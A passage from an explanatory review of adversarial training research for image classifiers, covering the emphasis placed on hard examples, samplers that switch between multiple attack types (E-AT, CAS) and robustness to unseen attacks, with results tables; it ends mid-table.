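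A second theorem covers nonlinear models and uses the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. A larger constant gives an attacker more room to change the output. The theorem gives a minimum value for the constant, and this minimum grows with

σ² + h² − C

where σ² measures how unpredictable the labels are, h how much the output can vary within the attack limit, and C the training loss under attack. The bound applies only when this expression is positive, which tends to happen late in training, once C is small. It is also higher for harder data and stronger attacks.

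Liu and colleagues estimated the constant for networks trained on each set of 10,000 images. All figures are in units of 10,000.

| Training images | Limit of 2/255 | Limit of 4/255 | Limit of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 5.9 | 6.1 | 14.5 |
| Random | 29.0 | 80.0 | 93.6 |
| Hardest | 72.4 | 117.6 | 567.2 |

At a limit of 8/255, the estimate for the hardest images is 39 times that for the easiest, compared with 12 times at 2/255. These numbers fit the theory, but they are upper bounds on the true constants, while the theorem gives a lower bound. Calculating the constants exactly isn't feasible for networks of this size.

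### Are hard images harmful in a normal training set?

To test the effect of hard images in a mixed dataset, rather than on their own, Liu and colleagues started with the 10,000 easiest images and added harder ones in stages. Adding the harder images still helped as long as training stopped early, so hard images can be useful if the model doesn't fit them too closely.

Lee and colleagues removed the 10,000 hardest images from the full training set, which raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing the 10,000 easiest instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.7%. Robustness began to fall when they removed more than roughly the hardest 20% of the images.

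Lee and colleagues argue that the model can learn many of the hardest images only by memorising them, because these images lack features that both identify the class and survive an attack. Under attack, the model correctly classified up to 100% of the 5,000 hardest images when it had trained on them, and 0% when it hadn't. This gap arises partly because they chose those images for being hard to classify. Another of their experiments is more convincing. Giving the 5,000 hardest images random labels hardly changed robust accuracy on test images, while doing the same to the 5,000 easiest lowered it.

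Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, found evidence that seems to contradict this. Robust overfitting still occurred when they removed high-loss images shortly before it would normally begin, but it disappeared when they removed low-loss images throughout training. The images mainly responsible were those whose loss became low only after the learning rate was cut.

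The two findings may be compatible because they define difficulty differently. Liu and colleagues average the loss over the whole of training, while Yu and colleagues use its current value. If the loss on an image stays high for 100 epochs and then drops because the model memorises it, the image is hard by the first definition but easy by the second. Both results could come from the same images, although neither study tests this.

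Difficulty also depends on the model. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained 60 versions of each network using six methods and ten random starts, checking each at its most robust point. All 60 versions of a small MobileNet-V2 failed on the same 8,979 training images, compared with 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a large wide residual network. So a developer who removes every image that a small model can't learn might throw away data that a larger one could use.

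### Putting less emphasis on hard labels

A gentler alternative to removing hard images is to train the model to be less confident in their labels. Lee and colleagues do this with label smoothing, which moves some of the target probability from the correct class to the others. The easiest image keeps a target of 1 for the correct class, and harder images get lower targets. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy under a strong attack from 51.8% to 54.0%. Smoothing every image equally, by the same average amount, gave only 52.0%, so most of the gain came from adapting the smoothing to difficulty.

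Lee and Chung found a similar effect when one model, the student, learns from the predictions of another, the teacher. If the teacher is confident about images the student can't learn robustly, the student memorises noise and becomes less robust. A teacher that is uncertain about those images avoids this, which helps explain why a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student.

Liu and colleagues did the reverse of GAIRAT by giving hard images less weight. They multiplied each image's loss by the probability the model gave the correct class under attack. In a fast form of adversarial training, this raised AutoAttack accuracy from 44.5% to 46.2% with the same network, number of epochs and number of passes per training step. Using the model's own past predictions as part of the target raised it to 51.2%. The baseline was a published result, but the compute was close to equal, and the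 comparison supports putting less emphasis on hard images.

### The case for emphasising hard images

Hard images still deserve attention, because giving them less weight could widen the gap in accuracy between classes. Fakorede and colleagues cite a model that, after adversarial training, classified 59% of attacked ships correctly but only 17% of attacked cats.

Misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART) is the best-known attempt to emphasise these images without GAIRAT's extreme weights. It penalises the model for changing its predictions when an image is attacked, and weights this penalty more heavily when the model has low confidence in the correct class on the unaltered image. MART does well against PGD, but under AutoAttack it is roughly level with standard adversarial training. In the CIFAR-10 comparison above, MART scored 51.2% and standard adversarial training scored 51.9%.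 Fakorede and colleagues found MART about one point ahead on Tiny ImageNet and 2.6 points behind on SVHN.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* reports signs of gradient masking in MART. MART's accuracy was 56.3% under an improved version of PGD, but 51.9% when the same attack used a different loss and 51.3% under an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the model. Reversing MART's weights, so that confident images received more regularisation, worked much better.

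The study's own method, ARoW, also emphasises vulnerable images, but it measures the model's confidence after the attack. Its accuracy was 55.2% under AutoAttack, compared with 54.7% for TRADES with the same label smoothing, and it was 1.3 points more accurate on unaltered images. The gain in robustness is small, but AutoAttack is a strong test. Under ten-step PGD, ARoW correctly classified 357 of the least robust test images, compared with 317 for TRADES, while results for the most robust group hardly changed.

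GAIRAT puts nearly all the weight on fitting the labels of hard images under attack. ARoW may avoid GAIRAT's problems because it applies extra weight only to keeping predictions the same before and after an attack, while still training on the labels of all the unaltered images. For example, a model that gives "cat" and "dog" similar probabilities for a blurry picture can meet this consistency requirement by giving the same probabilities after the attack. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about TRADES, whose robustness term uses the model's prediction on the unaltered image as its target, which reduces the pressure to memorise difficult labels.

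## Can a sampler that switches between attack types protect against all of them?

A sampler that switches between attack types can give a model some protection against every type it trains on, in about the same time as training against one. Training on the strongest attack for each image often protects slightly better, but takes two to three times as long with three attack types. Choosing the attacks adaptively instead of at random usually adds less than two percentage points of robustness.

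### Why robustness doesn't carry over

The methods in the last two sections mostly train and test a model on a single type of change, usually one that alters each pixel by no more than a small amount, but an attacker can choose another type. The three most common limits on an attack measure the size of a change differently. In the table, colour values run from 0 to 1, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them.

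| Limit | What it restricts | What the change can look like | Usual limit on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | The largest change to any value | Faint static over the whole picture | 8/255 |
| ℓ2 | The square root of the sum of squared changes | Soft smudges, stronger in some places | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 | The sum of the absolute changes | A few scattered specks | 12 |

An ℓ∞ attack at full strength moves all 3,072 values in an image by about 0.03, a total of eight times the ℓ1 limit. An ℓ1 attack can switch 12 values from 0 to 1, and each change is 32 times the ℓ∞ limit. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so a model that resists one attack may not resist the other. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained only on ℓ∞ attacks correctly classified 48.1% of images under ℓ∞ attacks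 but only 7.7% under ℓ1 attacks.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that in a simple setting no model can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. The model must tell apart two classes, +1 and −1. In the simplest version, one strong feature equals the class, and thousands of noisy weak features have a small average of +η for class +1 and −η for class −1. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift every feature by 2η, which reverses the weak features' averages but barely changes the strong feature. An ℓ1 attacker, whose changes can add up to 2 across all features, can apply the full amount to the strong feature and flip it.

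Suppose the model then receives an input whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features lean towards −1. This could be a +1 example after the ℓ∞ attack or a −1 example after the ℓ1 attack, and the two are statistically identical. Any answer the model gives is wrong for one of them, so its average error over the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than guessing.

Results on real images are less extreme. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, a model trained on several attacks usually had 5% to 10% more error than separate models trained on one attack each. The worst result was on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with all three limits. The model's apparent resistance to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks was partly due to gradient masking, and attacks that used no gradients cut its accuracy to 52%.

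### Five rules for combining attacks

The usual measure of success is union accuracy, which, as *S2O* (2026) notes, can't be higher than the accuracy under the most damaging single attack. Researchers have proposed several rules for choosing what to train on:

- MAX runs all three attacks on each image and trains on the result with the highest loss. This is similar to Group DRO, with attacks in place of groups and a separate choice for each image.
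- AVG also runs all three attacks, but trains on the average of their losses.
- MSD (multi steepest descent) builds one attack from all three types. At each step of the search, it tries an ℓ∞ step, an ℓ2 step and an ℓ1 step, and keeps whichever raises the loss most.
- SAT (stochastic adversarial training) picks one of the three attacks at random for each batch.
- E-AT (extreme norm adversarial training) picks either ℓ1 or ℓ∞ for each batch, depending on how well the model is doing, and never uses ℓ2.

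E-AT, which Croce and Hein developed, chooses attack p with probability

err_p / (err₁ + err∞)

where err_p is the model's average error on the batches so far in this epoch that used attack p. The program needs no extra attacks to calculate it. For the ResNet-18 above, the test errors are 92.3% under ℓ1 and 51.9% under ℓ∞. If the training errors were the same, E-AT would choose ℓ1 for 64% of batches.

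Croce and Hein fine-tuned this model for three epochs with each rule. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Rule | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 83.7 | 48.1 | 59.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | – |
| AVG | 84.2 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 46.9 | 40.6 | 479 |
| SAT | 83.5 | 43.5 | 68.0 | 47.4 | 41.0 | 161 |
| MAX | 82.2 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 46.1 | 42.2 | 466 |
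| E-AT | 82.7 | 44.3 | 68.1 | 48.7 | 42.2 | 160 |
| MSD | 82.2 | 44.9 | 67.1 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 306 |

All five rules raised union accuracy more than fivefold and lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by three to five points. E-AT scored 1.2 points above SAT and 0.4 points below MSD, and took about half as long as MSD. Its gap to MSD is smaller than its standard deviation between runs (0.8 points).

These comparisons give each rule the same number of epochs, which favours rules that take longer per epoch. In another experiment, E-AT reached a union accuracy of 43.1% after five epochs. Five epochs of E-AT take about 800 seconds and three epochs of MSD take 918, so E-AT is at least competitive at equal compute. However, the 43.1% probably comes from a single run, and E-AT scored 41.2% after three epochs in the same experiment.

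When Croce and Hein trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, the slower rules, MAX and MSD, reached higher union accuracy (44.0% and 43.9%) than E-AT (42.4%) and SAT (40.4%). E-AT could have trained two or three times as long for the same compute, but robust overfitting might have limited the benefit.

The strength of the test attack matters more than any of these differences. The paper that introduced MSD reported a union accuracy of 47.0% for its model, which Croce and Hein's stronger attacks reduced to 41.4%.

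Fine-tuning is also practical for large models. Croce and Hein fine-tuned a very large network, already trained on ℓ∞ attacks, with three epochs of E-AT. Its union accuracy rose from 8.1% to 51.2%, but its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%.

### Why two attacks can cover a third

E-AT reached 68.1% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks without training on them, close to the 68.7% of a ResNet-18 trained from scratch only on ℓ2 attacks. Croce and Hein explain this with a geometric argument about linear classifiers.

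In a linear classifier with weights w, a change δ to the input moves the score by w·δ. Suppose δ is a mixture of a change δ₁ within the ℓ1 limit and a change δ∞ within the ℓ∞ limit:

δ = tδ₁ + (1 − t)δ∞, with t between 0 and 1

The score then moves by t(w·δ₁) + (1 − t)(w·δ∞). This is a weighted average of the two effects, so it can't exceed the larger of them. If neither δ₁ nor δ∞ can flip the answer, no mixture of them can either. The set of all such mixtures is called the convex hull of the two sets.

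The convex hull contains many changes that break both limits. With ε₁ and ε∞ as the two limits, it includes every change with an ℓ2 size of up to roughly

√(ε₁ × ε∞) = √(12 × 8/255) ≈ 0.61

Including mixtures extends the argument to cover the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Otherwise it would cover only ℓ2 changes of up to 0.22, because larger ones can fall outside both original sets.

Neural networks aren't linear, but many common ones are piecewise linear, so the argument could hold approximately. Croce and Hein checked which attack produced the highest loss during MAX training. It was ℓ∞ three to four times as often as ℓ1, and almost never ℓ2, so training on ℓ2 as well would have made little difference.

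The argument also implies that E-AT should not fully protect against ℓ2 attacks on MNIST. The standard limits there are 0.3 for ℓ∞ and 10 for ℓ1, so the hull covers ℓ2 changes only up to about 1.7, while the ℓ2 test allows 2. E-AT scored 56.4% under ℓ2 attacks, compared with 65.7% for SAT, which trains on them. SAT's average union accuracy was also higher, at 53.9% compared with 50.6%.

An attacker can also combine attacks on the same image. Tramèr and Boneh prove that a linear classifier that resists two of these limits separately also resists their mixtures, and their CIFAR-10 networks behaved in much the same way. But combining ℓ∞ noise with a small rotation can be stronger than either attack alone, so a high union accuracy over noise and rotations could overstate how well the model resists an attacker who uses both at once.

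### How much does adaptive choice add?

Unlike SAT, E-AT leaves out ℓ2 and adapts its probabilities. Croce and Hein separated these effects by testing a version of E-AT that chooses between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ with equal probability. The figures are union accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10.

| Training | SAT | E-AT, equal probabilities | E-AT, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an ℓ∞ model | 41.0 | 42.2 | 42.2 |
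| Fine-tuning an ℓ2 model | 37.2 | 38.9 | 39.4 |
| Fine-tuning an ℓ1 model | 38.2 | 39.6 | 40.3 |
| ResNet-18 from scratch | 40.4 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| Wide residual network from scratch | 45.7 | 45.1 | 46.4 |

In the first row, leaving out ℓ2 accounts for the whole gain over SAT. About a third of SAT's batches use ℓ2, which the other two attacks largely cover. Adaptive choice adds 0.5 points in the second row and 0.7 in the third, which is close to the variation between runs. It adds the most, 1.3 points, on the wide network, where leaving out ℓ2 doesn't help.

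The sampling formula suggests why the effect is so small. After the ℓ∞ model is fine-tuned, its test errors are 51.3% under ℓ1 and 55.7% under ℓ∞. With these errors, E-AT would choose ℓ1 48% of the time, which is almost a coin flip. The errors stay further apart when fine-tuning starts from the ℓ1 model, where E-AT would choose ℓ∞ 66% of the time at the start and 57% at the end.

After one epoch of fine-tuning on ImageNet, E-AT beat SAT by 2.3 points when starting from an ℓ∞ model and by 2.0 when starting from an ℓ2 model. Croce and Hein don't report ImageNet results for the version with equal probabilities, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from adaptive choice.

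### Improving the loss or the model instead

Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, argue that random sampling can't match worst-case training on union accuracy because it doesn't always train on the strongest attack. Their method runs both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ1 attack on each image and trains on the stronger one. For images that the model still classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack, it also penalises differences between the model's predictions under the two attacks. This penalty helps the model keep its ℓ∞ robustness while learning to resist ℓ1.

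A ResNet-18 trained from scratch with this method reached a union accuracy of 44.6% under AutoAttack. *S2O* improved on the method by adding another form of regularisation.

*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) changes the model instead, sending each input to specialised sub-networks. Its union accuracy was 18.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.2% for MSD, and 39.7% on a 100-class version of ImageNet, compared with 35.8%. These gains are larger than those from adaptive choice in the table above, but the CIFAR-100 model still fails against at least one attack on more than 80% of images.

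### Calibrated Adversarial Sampling

Running every attack on every image is feasible with three attacks but not with the 21 in *Calibrated Adversarial Sampling* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025). These include one for each of the three limits above, 17 "semantic" attacks such as fog, blur, wood grain and whirlpool distortion, and one based on a model of human perception. The paper's method, CAS, chooses among them with a bandit algorithm that treats each attack as one option, or arm.

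E-AT favours the attack with the highest error. CAS instead favours attacks that seem to be making the model more robust, either to themselves or to others. The reward for attack v has two parts:

R_v = −w_v × slope(log L_v) + Σ over k ≠ v of w_k × share_{v,k} × log(L_k,before / L_k,now)

L_v is the loss under attack v, and w_v is a weight that the developer chooses according to how important the attack is. The first part comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the most recent losses under v. If the loss is falling, the slope is negative and the reward is positive. Taking logarithms makes attacks with large losses comparable to attacks with small ones.

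The second part estimates how training on v affects the other attacks. Suppose that between two uses of fog, the program chose blur six times and ℓ1 four times, and the loss under fog fell from 1.0 to 0.9. The logarithm of 1.0/0.9 is about 0.105. If fog has a weight of 1, blur gets 60% of this as reward (0.063) and ℓ1 gets 40% (0.042). Using the losses it already has saves the program from running extra attacks, but it never tests whether blur caused the improvement, so an attack can receive credit for another's effect.

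The program then adds an exploration bonus, which keeps it from neglecting attacks whose rewards are out of date:

score_v = exp(α × R_v) + √(2 ln N / N_v)

N_v is the number of times the program has chosen attack v, N is the total for all attacks, and α controls how much the rewards matter. The probability of choosing v is

π_v = w_v × score_v / Σ over j of w_j × score_j

The table shows how this works for three invented attacks with equal weights, with α = 10 as in the main experiments.

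| Attack | Reward | Times chosen | Probability without bonus | Probability with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 60 | 51% | 40% |
| B | 0 | 30 | 31% | 30% |
| C | −0.05 | 10 | 19% | 30% |

After choosing an attack, the program trains on a loss that weights the attacked images by 8/9 and the unaltered ones by 1/9.

### How attacks interfere with each other

The second part of the reward is useful only if training on one attack changes the model's accuracy under others. To measure these effects, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on each of 11 attacks separately, for three epochs each, and recorded how its accuracy changed under all 11. This gave a matrix of 121 changes.

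Accuracy fell by about 1.3 percentage points on average. Training on Gabor noise, a striped texture, raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points across the 11 attacks, while training on wood grain lowered it by 10.8. Training on ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks helped against most of the semantic attacks, but training on most semantic attacks made the model less robust to ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. Some of these results are probably noisy, since training on certain attacks lowered robustness to those same attacks.

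Wang and colleagues explain the losses by how far the model's parameters move during training on one attack. For small movements, the change in average loss over two attacks is at most about

−g × s × cos ψ + ½ × λ × s²

where s is the distance the parameters move, g is the length of the average loss's gradient, ψ is the angle between that gradient and the current attack's gradient, and λ is the largest curvature of the average loss. The first term is the benefit and grows in proportion to s, but the second grows with its square. The average loss is sure to fall only while s is below 2g cos ψ / λ. This limit is small when the two attacks' gradients conflict, so long periods of training on one attack can undo what the model learnt from another. Switching attacks often keeps each movement short.

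Even random switching gives much of this benefit. Its average accuracy was 0.2 to 2.9 points higher than that of cycling through the 21 attacks in a fixed order.

### Results with 21 attacks

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18 models for ten epochs and compared CAS with the other rules on all 21 attacks. The table shows weighted average robust accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over five runs.

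| Dataset | SAT | E-AT | AVG | CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.41 ± 0.40 | 51.50 ± 0.33 | 51.46 ± 0.23 | 51.79 ± 0.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.53 ± 0.46 | 27.62 ± 0.48 | 27.43 ± 0.32 | 27.99 ± 0.37 |
| SVHN | 55.91 ± 0.73 | 56.32 ± 0.71 | 56.33 ± 0.41 | 57.76 ± 0.67 |

CAS has the highest average on every dataset, but its lead over random choice on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is about as large as the variation between runs. With five runs each, those leads could easily be due to chance. The 1.85-point lead on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, is much more convincing.

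The averages also depend on how the attacks are weighted. On the two CIFAR datasets, the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks each count six times as much as each of the other 18, so those three make up half the average. On CIFAR-10, CAS scored 0.9 points below random choice on these three and 1.7 points above it on the other 18. Its lead would disappear if the three counted for about two thirds of the average, and would grow to 1.3 points if all 21 attacks counted equally.

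These figures are averages over the 21 attacks, not union accuracy. A model could average 52% and still fail on nearly every image under at least one attack, so an attacker who can choose the attack for each image might succeed much more often than the averages suggest.

The strongest argument for sampling here is that it saves time. Fine-tuning took 2,408 seconds with CAS and 2,387 with random choice, but 47,241 with AVG, which runs all 21 attacks on every batch. AVG's running time grows in proportion to the number of attacks. CAS scored higher than AVG on all three datasets with about a twentieth of the compute, and random choice did about as well as AVG.

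Wang and colleagues also tested CAS with parts removed. Without the exploration bonus, the average fell by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Without the reward for effects on other attacks, it fell to 51.42% on CIFAR-10, 27.54% on CIFAR-100 and 55.77% on SVHN, almost exactly the results of random choice. Choosing attacks by their own recent progress apparently worked no better than choosing them at random.

In another test, lowering α from 10 to 1 greatly reduced the rewards' influence, but the average fell by only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on each of the other two datasets. We would expect a larger drop if the precise rewards were responsible for most of the gain on SVHN, so this result makes their role less clear.

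### What "unforeseen" means here

A workshop version of the study is titled *Generalizing Robustness from ℓ_p to Unforeseen Attack via Calibrated Adversarial Sampling*. Wang and colleagues use "unforeseen" to mean attacks that the model did not encounter in its original training, before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning included all 21 attacks in the main comparison, so none was new to the model when it was tested, and the results show how well a sampler can divide training time among known attacks.

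One of their experiments gives limited evidence about attacks left out of fine-tuning. They divided the 18 attacks other than ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 into six groups of three and added the groups to fine-tuning one at a time. Average accuracy over all attacks rose steadily, as expected when more of the test attacks are also used in training, while accuracy under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 fell slightly.

When the fourth group (edge, fog and texture attacks) was added to fine-tuning, accuracy fell slightly on the fifth (prison, whirlpool and polka-dot attacks), which had not yet been added. It did not clearly improve until the model trained on those attacks.

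## Does adaptive sampling help against attacks that were absent from training?

Training can give a model some resistance to unseen attacks, but the clearest gains have come from training on a broader attack or penalising large changes in the model's output. How much adaptive sampling contributes is unknown, because the studies that used it on unseen attacks had no control with uniform sampling. In Go, repeatedly training a program against newly trained opponents made it harder to beat, but further opponents still learned to beat it.

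### What a fair test needs

The test attacks must be absent from both training and tuning. A developer who trains ten versions of a defence and keeps the one that does best against artificial fog has used fog to choose the defence, even if no foggy image appeared in training. Leave-one-attack-out tests are standard in spoof detection, where a system has to tell a live face or voice from a fake. Researchers might train a face-spoof detector on printed photographs and replayed videos, test it on masks, then repeat the process with a different attack type left out.

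Testing whether adaptive sampling helps also requires a control model that trains on the same attacks with the same total compute but draws them with equal probability. Suppose a model trained on one attack scores 20% against an unseen attack, the control trained on five attacks scores 28%, and a model trained on the same five with adaptive sampling scores 29%. Eight of the nine points then come from the variety of attacks and only one from adaptivity. Without the control, researchers would attribute all nine points to adaptive sampling.

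Finally, tests should assume that the attacker knows the defence. In *Position*, Dai and colleagues describe robustness as a game in which the defender chooses a training method, then the attacker uses any information about that method to decide how to search for bad inputs. For example, the reweighting method GAIRAT looked strong until researchers rescaled its scores.

### Benchmarks of unseen attacks

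Kang and colleagues designed a benchmark around their fog, snow and other test-time attacks. The score for one attack is

100 × (sum of the model's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies from training on that attack)

where each sum covers six attack strengths. A score of 100 therefore means that the model does as well as if its developers had known about the attack in advance. The last column of the table averages this score over six attacks that none of these models trained on: ℓ1, warping, JPEG compression, fog, snow and Gabor noise. The models are ResNet-50s trained on 100 classes of ImageNet, and ℓ∞ limits are in brightness levels.

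| Training | Unaltered accuracy (%) | ℓ∞ score | Score on unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, limit of 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, limit of 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, best limit | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together, best limits | 68.4 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Some robustness carries over to unseen attacks. Training on ℓ2 attacks substantially improved the scores against every unseen attack except fog, even though warping and snow look nothing like ℓ2 noise. But raising the ℓ∞ limit from 4 to 32 levels improved the ℓ∞ score by 16 points and lowered the score on unseen attacks by more than 10. OpenAI, where part of the work took place, also notes that robustness to a known distortion can reduce robustness to unseen ones. An adaptive method that keeps strengthening one attack could therefore keep improving robustness to that attack while reducing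 robustness to others.

The last row is a test of variety, using the MAX rule with two attacks. Training took twice as much compute as with ℓ2 alone, and the gain on unseen attacks was 0.2 points.

A later version of the benchmark by Kang and colleagues, with Maximilian Kaufmann as first author, has 19 attacks, of which eight are for the final test and eleven are available for tuning. Attackers have full access to the model, and developers may not block them from computing gradients. The score is now the average accuracy over the eight test attacks. On the full ImageNet dataset, a ResNet-50 scored 1.6% after ordinary training, 10.0% after ℓ∞ training and 13.9% after ℓ2 training. DINOv2, a much larger model that learned from a huge set of images without adversarial training, reached about 27%, so a better base model can help more than adversarial training.

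Kang and colleagues also tested a method that trains on several attack types and learns what noise to add to the images. They report that it scored 51.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 21.4% for the best model trained on one attack. But elsewhere they report 45.8% for an ℓ2-trained model with the same architecture, so the real gain may be closer to five points than thirty. The comparison also can't separate the effect of training on several attack types from the effect of the learned noise.

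These averages can hide complete failures. *Position* cites a wide-ranging benchmark in which the best defence scored only 3.3% against its worst attack.

### Training on a region that contains the new attack

The simplest reason robustness can carry over to a new attack is that the attack lies within the training region. If every change the attacker is allowed to make belongs to the set S used in training, the attacker can't cause a loss higher than the maximum over S. The same reasoning explains the guarantee for mixtures of groups and E-AT's resistance to ℓ2 attacks after training only on ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

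A developer can therefore try to prepare for unknown attacks by making S very large. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, aim to include every change that a person would not notice. No formula for human perception exists, so they use a neural network to approximate it. The program passes two images through the network, normalises the internal activations, and collects them in a long list φ(x). The perceptual distance between the images is

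d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

In a study with human participants, this distance correlated well with how visible people found seven kinds of changes.

The strongest attack in the study looks for an altered image x̃ that maximises

L(x̃) − λ × max(0, d(x̃, x) − ε)

where L measures how strongly the model prefers a wrong class. The penalty is zero while the image stays within the perceptual limit ε and grows once it goes further. The program adjusts λ until it finds an image within the limit. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses a faster version of this attack and trains the model on the results.

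Laidlaw and colleagues tested PAT on 100 classes of ImageNet against five attacks not used in its training: ℓ2, ℓ∞, warping, recolouring and JPEG. PAT's union accuracy was 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training and 0.5% for ℓ∞ training. This is strong evidence that a broader training region helps. But several of the test attacks lie almost entirely within that region, so they differed little in substance from the attacks used in training. Attacks that paste a conspicuous patch onto an image lie outside the region.

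The gain was smaller in the later benchmark by Kang and colleagues, where PAT averaged 26.2% accuracy over eight unseen attacks, compared with 22.6% for the best model trained on an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attack. PAT uses only one attack type, so a sampler cannot choose between types.

### Making the model less sensitive

Robustness can also carry over to attacks outside the training region if they work by changing the same features of the model. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* makes this precise. Let S be the set of changes used in training and T a larger set that contains S. If h(x) is the list of features the model computes from an image, its variation under T is

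V(h, T) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

This is the largest difference an attacker could make to the features, averaged over the data. The difference between the worst-case losses is then at most

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T)

where ρ and σ are the maximum rates at which the loss and the final classification layer can change.

A developer who doesn't know T can't calculate V(h, T), so the theory assumes an expansion function s such that V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) and s(V(h, S)) falls to zero as V(h, S) does. If such a function exists, reducing the variation under the known attack also limits the variation under the unknown one.

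A single linear feature w·x shows how this works. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the variation is 2 × (8/255) × Σ|wᵢ|, and under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 it is 2 × 0.5 × √(Σwᵢ²). The square root can't exceed the sum of absolute values, so the ℓ2 variation is at most about 16 times the ℓ∞ variation. Halving the ℓ∞ variation therefore halves this upper bound on the ℓ2 variation. But the bound can be very loose. If the weights are equal across all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, the ℓ2 variation is only 0.29 times the ℓ∞ variation.

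If S contains only the unaltered image, no expansion function exists in general, because the variation is then zero for every model, including those that an attacker can easily fool. For neural networks, there is no proof that an expansion function exists or that none does. Measurements on 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 models fitted a straight line with a fairly small slope, but only for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

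The resulting method, variation regularisation, adds a penalty to the adversarial training loss. For each image, it searches for two allowed changes that make the model's outputs as different as possible, and the penalty is λ times that difference. The table shows accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the rows below the second, the attacker can choose between the training attack and the one named in that row.

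| Test | ℓ∞ training | ℓ∞ with penalty | ℓ2 training | ℓ2 with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 82.8 | 72.9 | 88.5 | 85.2 |
| Training attack | 47.5 | 48.8 | 66.7 | 67.4 |
| ℓ∞, limit of 12/255 | 28.1 | 33.7 | 6.4 | 13.4 |
| ℓ2, limit of 1 | 24.9 | 24.4 | 34.7 | 40.7 |
| Warping | 4.4 | 18.6 | 0.8 | 34.4 |
| All of these and recolouring | 2.5 | 12.6 | 0.3 | 11.8 |

The largest gains are against warping, which is also the attack least like those used in training. Even so, the models fail on almost nine in ten images when the attacker can choose the attack freely. The penalty also lowers the ℓ∞ model's accuracy on unaltered images by ten points and adds to the computing time.

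The penalty also raised PAT's average accuracy on unseen attacks, from 26.2% to 29.5% in the benchmark by Kang and colleagues. Each model trained on one kind of attack, so these gains don't depend on adaptive sampling.

### Adding attacks one at a time

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, study a setting where a developer learns about new attacks over time and fine-tunes the model on each one. At each stage, the later attacks test the model's robustness to unseen attacks.

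Their bound doesn't require one attack's set of changes to contain the other's. Let h(x) now be the model's class scores, and let

Dₖ(x) = max over x′ in Cₖ(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂

be the furthest that attack k can move those scores, where Cₖ is the set of changes it allows. If L₁ is the higher of the two attacks' expected losses and L₂ the lower, then with high probability

L₁ − L₂ ≤ M × (average of D₁(x) + D₂(x) over n images) + error

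M is the maximum rate at which the loss can change, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If neither attack can move the scores far, both losses must be close to the loss on unaltered images, and therefore to each other. The method penalises Dₖ for whichever known attack is in use. It can't directly reduce the term for an unknown attack, so it relies on some of the benefit carrying over.

In the main experiment on CIFAR-10, a wide residual network was trained first on ℓ2 attacks, then on warping, ℓ∞ and recolouring in that order. After the ℓ2 stage, the penalty raised accuracy under warping from 2.1% to 48.2%, under ℓ∞ from 28.4% to 34.0% and under recolouring from 44.9% to 65.5%. Accuracy under ℓ2 hardly changed, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.2% to 89.4%. Training with the penalty took 17.2 hours instead of 8.7, so the two runs did not use equal compute, but longer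 training on ℓ2 alone seems unlikely to produce a 46-point gain against warping.

The fine-tuning stages are more relevant to sampling because one of the rules is E-AT's adaptive sampler, extended to work with any list of attacks. The table compares this sampler with training only on the newest attack and with MAX, which trains on the strongest known attack for each image. All figures are percentage accuracies under attacks the model had not yet trained on.

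| Fine-tuning rule | ℓ∞, after adding warping | Recolouring, after adding warping | Recolouring, after also adding ℓ∞ |
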